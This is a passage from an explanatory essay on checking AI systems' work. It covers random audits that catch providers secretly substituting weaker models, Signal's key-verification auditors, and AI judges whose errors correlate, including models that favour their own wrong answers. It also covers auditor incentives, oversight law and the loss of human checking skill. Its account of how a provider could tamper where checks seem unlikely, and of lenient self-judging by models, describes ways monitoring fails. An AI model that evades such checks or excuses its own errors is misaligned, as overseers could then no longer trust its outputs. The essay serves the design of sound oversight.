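Suppose running the model costs 1 cent per reply (C), each reply earns 1.2 cents (R), the penalty for cheating is $1 (S) and a tenth of the servers might collude (r). The software then has to repeat about 1.1% of requests. The method requires honest servers to give identical replies, so Zhang and Wang use fixed seeds and repeatable arithmetic. They trigger the checks automatically because users can rarely tell when a server has used a weaker model.

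These rules work only if the provider can't predict which replies an auditor will check. Guo and colleagues' auditor therefore poses as a customer until it has received the reply. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider commits to its records before the customer chooses which parts to recompute. In the paper's example, a customer who checks ten of a computation's 1,000 blocks at random has about a 65% chance of catching a provider that tampered with 100 of them. If the customer starts checking before the computation has finished, the provider may notice a pattern and tamper where checks seem less likely.

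A failed check also has to be convincing evidence of cheating. The statistical tests of coding agents wrongly flagged many honest services, so a regulator could not fairly fine a provider for failing one. A proof tied to the published weights would be stronger evidence. Someone must then act on the failure, for example by fining the provider or cancelling a contract.

### One wrong answer to one patient

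An auditor who checks 1% of replies has a 1% chance of seeing a single wrong answer (k = 1), and may not read it until after the patient has taken the ibuprofen. Penalties also do little to deter unintentional mistakes.

Sampling is still useful for estimating how often answers are wrong. If a pharmacist reviewed 1% of the chatbot's replies, the clinic could learn that the error rate had risen and stop using the chatbot. This would protect later patients, but protecting the first patient to get a wrong answer would require checking every reply before anyone acted on it.

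### How Signal checks encryption keys

The messaging app Signal introduced a form of delegated verification in August 2026. If a hacked server gives Bob a false encryption key for Alice, they can now detect it without comparing safety numbers. Yen (2026), in *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*, describes the new system:

1. Signal records new accounts and changes to existing ones in a log. It can add entries, but others would notice if it altered or removed old ones.
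2. Auditors check that each new version of the log keeps everything in the previous version, then sign it. They sign only one version, so Signal can't show Alice one log and Bob another.
3. Alice's app regularly looks up her own entry and checks that the key is hers.
4. Bob can tap a button to check Alice's key against the log.

The work is divided this way because the auditors can't tell whether a key is really Alice's. They see only scrambled entries, without phone numbers or keys. Alice's phone has her real key, but it can't check whether Bob is seeing the same log.

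Yen names two outside auditors, the internet company Cloudflare and the security firm Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits counts three, because the app also requires a signature from an auditor that Signal runs. If any of the three signatures is missing or more than seven days old, the check fails and the app displays a warning. A hacked server could therefore show people different logs for at most a week before warnings appeared.

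A successful check shows that a key belongs to a phone number, but it doesn't confirm that the number is Alice's. It doesn't protect Bob if someone has taken over her account, and it works only if his app has her current phone number. If Alice's app finds a false key, she has to warn Bob some other way.

A failed check is weak evidence of an attack. Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?* explains that automatic verification can also become unavailable because a contact has changed their number or a phone's clock is wrong. Signal then recommends comparing safety numbers, the check that automatic verification was meant to make easier. People who often see harmless failures may learn to ignore them.

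An AI provider could use a similar log for commitments to its models' weights, so that it could not show auditors one commitment and customers another. But while Alice's phone stores her key, a customer's device has no record of which weights are right, so an auditor would have to test the model and sign the commitment to its weights. The customer's software could then reject any reply without a valid proof, much as Apple's devices reject a server that fails their check.

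### Automated checkers that share errors

An automated checker can examine every reply before anyone acts on it. In Anthropic's coding experiment, a classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than the human testers did. The main weakness of an AI checker is that it may misinterpret a question in the same way as the model it checks.

This is a particular problem when a model checks its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. The models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, even after the analysis adjusted for some models being more lenient overall. So if the clinician opens a new chat and asks the same model to check its reply about warfarin, that check may not help much.

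Using different models helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested AI judges that chose the better of two replies. Ten of the judges came from five open-weight models, each with two kinds of instructions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, where 0 means that one judge's errors say nothing about another's and 1 means that the judges always err together. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

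10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

More capable models shared even more errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, and each was right on 91% to 93% of one set of questions. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

Suppose two judges are each wrong in 80 of 1,000 cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about six cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong in about 48, so the second judge is right in only about 32 of the 80 cases the first gets wrong.

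Adding weaker models to the group gives more independent evidence but doesn't necessarily improve its decisions. A majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed group of eleven.

Studies of other tasks have also found shared errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models' mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. It notes that unclear instructions and disagreement among the human graders could explain some of the overlap.

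A second model may still find errors that the first one misses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by an AI model. Two fresh reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by another company's model found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so that model may have been the better reviewer. The evidence is also weak because Song excluded one set of reviews of uncertain origin and could not fully verify some others.

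A checker that uses a different source of information is less likely to share the model's errors. For example, a program that looks up drug pairs in a database would not misread the question as a language model might, though the database could contain an error that the model also learned. A clinic could measure how well any checker works by giving it replies with known mistakes.

### Who pays the auditor

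An auditor may also have little reason to do the work. *It Takes Two* (2024) shows that when everyone else is honest, a paid checker gains by reporting "success" without checking, because the report would be the same either way and the checker saves the cost of checking. Zhang and Wang reduce this temptation by hiding the first server's answer until the second has computed its own. A regulator could also plant known faults and see whether the auditor finds them.

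Raising the penalty for cheating may not help if auditors choose how often to check. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) discusses this "paradox of penalties". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a check costs the auditor $2 and finding a substitution is worth $100 to it. The auditor will check only if it expects at least 2% of replies to be substituted. If the provider gains one cent from each substitution and faces a $1 penalty when caught, it will cheat only if the auditor checks less than 1% of replies. The two sides settle at 2% of replies substituted and 1% checked. A larger penalty would reduce the checking but leave substitution at 2%.

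If a regulator doubles the penalty, half as many checks are enough to deter the provider, so the auditor checks only 0.5% of replies and the provider still substitutes 2%. But if finding a substitution becomes worth only $20 to the auditor, perhaps because the provider is its client and would take its business elsewhere, the provider substitutes 10%. In this model, the auditor's incentives matter more than the size of the penalty. Researchers disagree about how well the result holds when the two sides deal with each other repeatedly.

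A rule that fixes the number of checks avoids this problem. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes using a lottery to choose a fixed share of important AI safety claims for independent testing. Developers could not steer auditors away from their weakest claims under this rule. However, a wealthy developer might still produce records that look convincing but mean little.

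Requiring regular audits is not enough if each one is superficial. India's data-protection rules require some large organisations to have an independent audit every year. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects eight of an organisation's 20 safeguards and recognises 80% of the faults in them. The chance of finding a particular fault is 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% in one year and 1 − 0.68<sup>3</sup> = 69% over three. If automated tools let the auditor inspect all 20 equally well, the chance would be 80% in the first year.

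Trail of Bits says nobody pays it to audit Signal, so it has no fee to lose by reporting a fault. But testing an AI model costs far more than checking signatures on a log, so volunteers are unlikely to do enough of it. Relying on a few auditors also concentrates trust in them. The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are talking to* points out that Cloudflare audits the key logs of both Signal and WhatsApp. Signal's app requires every auditor's signature, so one dishonest auditor can't approve a false log alone.

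### What auditors may see and what the law requires

The access an auditor needs depends on the claim. Signal's auditors don't need to see any private data, and Guo and colleagues' auditor doesn't need the model's weights. Finding out how a model behaves, and why, often takes much more access, and more time than the three days Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra. An evaluator working inside a developer's offices could follow a model for months and inspect internal records at short notice. But the developer would still control access to the building and data, so the evaluator would need a guaranteed right to see records and publish findings.

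California's law on advanced AI models, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. As enacted, it does not require them to hire an auditor. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for independent outside evaluation of the models that pose the greatest risks, with some exceptions.

The EU's AI Act also relies on people to oversee AI systems in use. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. According to The National Law Review, an amending law postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

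Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that the Act doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent when AI does the routine work.

### Will people lose the ability to check?

Gan and Gan argue that a better automated checker can leave an organisation less able to cope when the checker fails. Suppose a pharmacist and a program both check the chatbot's replies. As the program improves, the pharmacist finds fewer errors that it missed, so the clinic has less reason to pay for the pharmacist's practice and training. If the program then stops working, the clinic depends on a pharmacist who is out of practice.

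They illustrate this with a mathematical model of three organisations that differ only in the quality of their automated checker.

| Automated checker | Errors found while it works | Errors found when it first fails | Errors found ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

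These figures are simulated and depend on their assumptions. The organisations in the model bear the full consequences of missed errors and foresee the loss of skill, so carelessness does not explain the result. The best checker is still worth having on average, because over a long period that includes failures, the organisation using it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation using the least informative checker.

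Evidence from workplaces is consistent with some loss of skill. Gan and Gan cite Budzyń and colleagues' study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. After several centres introduced AI assistance, doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of the procedures they performed without AI, down from 28.4%. The study was observational, so differences in patients or effort could explain some of the decline. In aviation, simulator tests found that pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control skills better than the mental skills needed for manual flying. Gan and Gan acknowledge that none of this evidence isolates the mechanism in their model.

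One reply is that organisations can require practice. A US nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months to keep an active licence, and must also pass an annual operating test. A US airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. But organisations have to enforce and measure that practice. In 2013, US regulators encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often, and three years later a government inspector found that the regulators could not easily tell how often pilots flew manually.

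Organisations can't wait until the checker fails to start training staff. Suppose staff lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To have enough skill in all four periods, they must start with 1/0.9<sup>3</sup>, or about 1.37 times the amount they need. In Gan and Gan's model, always having enough skill to find at least half the errors raises costs by about 15% for the organisation with the best checker, and doesn't raise them for the other two.

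Organisations can also prepare in ways that need less skill, such as pausing the service, keeping a second checker or having staff refer more doubtful cases for further review. In the model, when staff flag 20% of correct items instead of 5%, the share of errors they find without the best checker rises from 21.5% to 50.6%.

The objection matters less for some claims than for others. Clinicians have never been able to tell which weights produced a reply, so they lose no skill when software checks this for them. But they do know about drug interactions, and could forget what they know if software did that checking too. A clinic could have its pharmacists judge some replies, including a few with planted errors, before they see the automated result. This would keep the pharmacists in practice and show the clinic how many errors they catch on their own.
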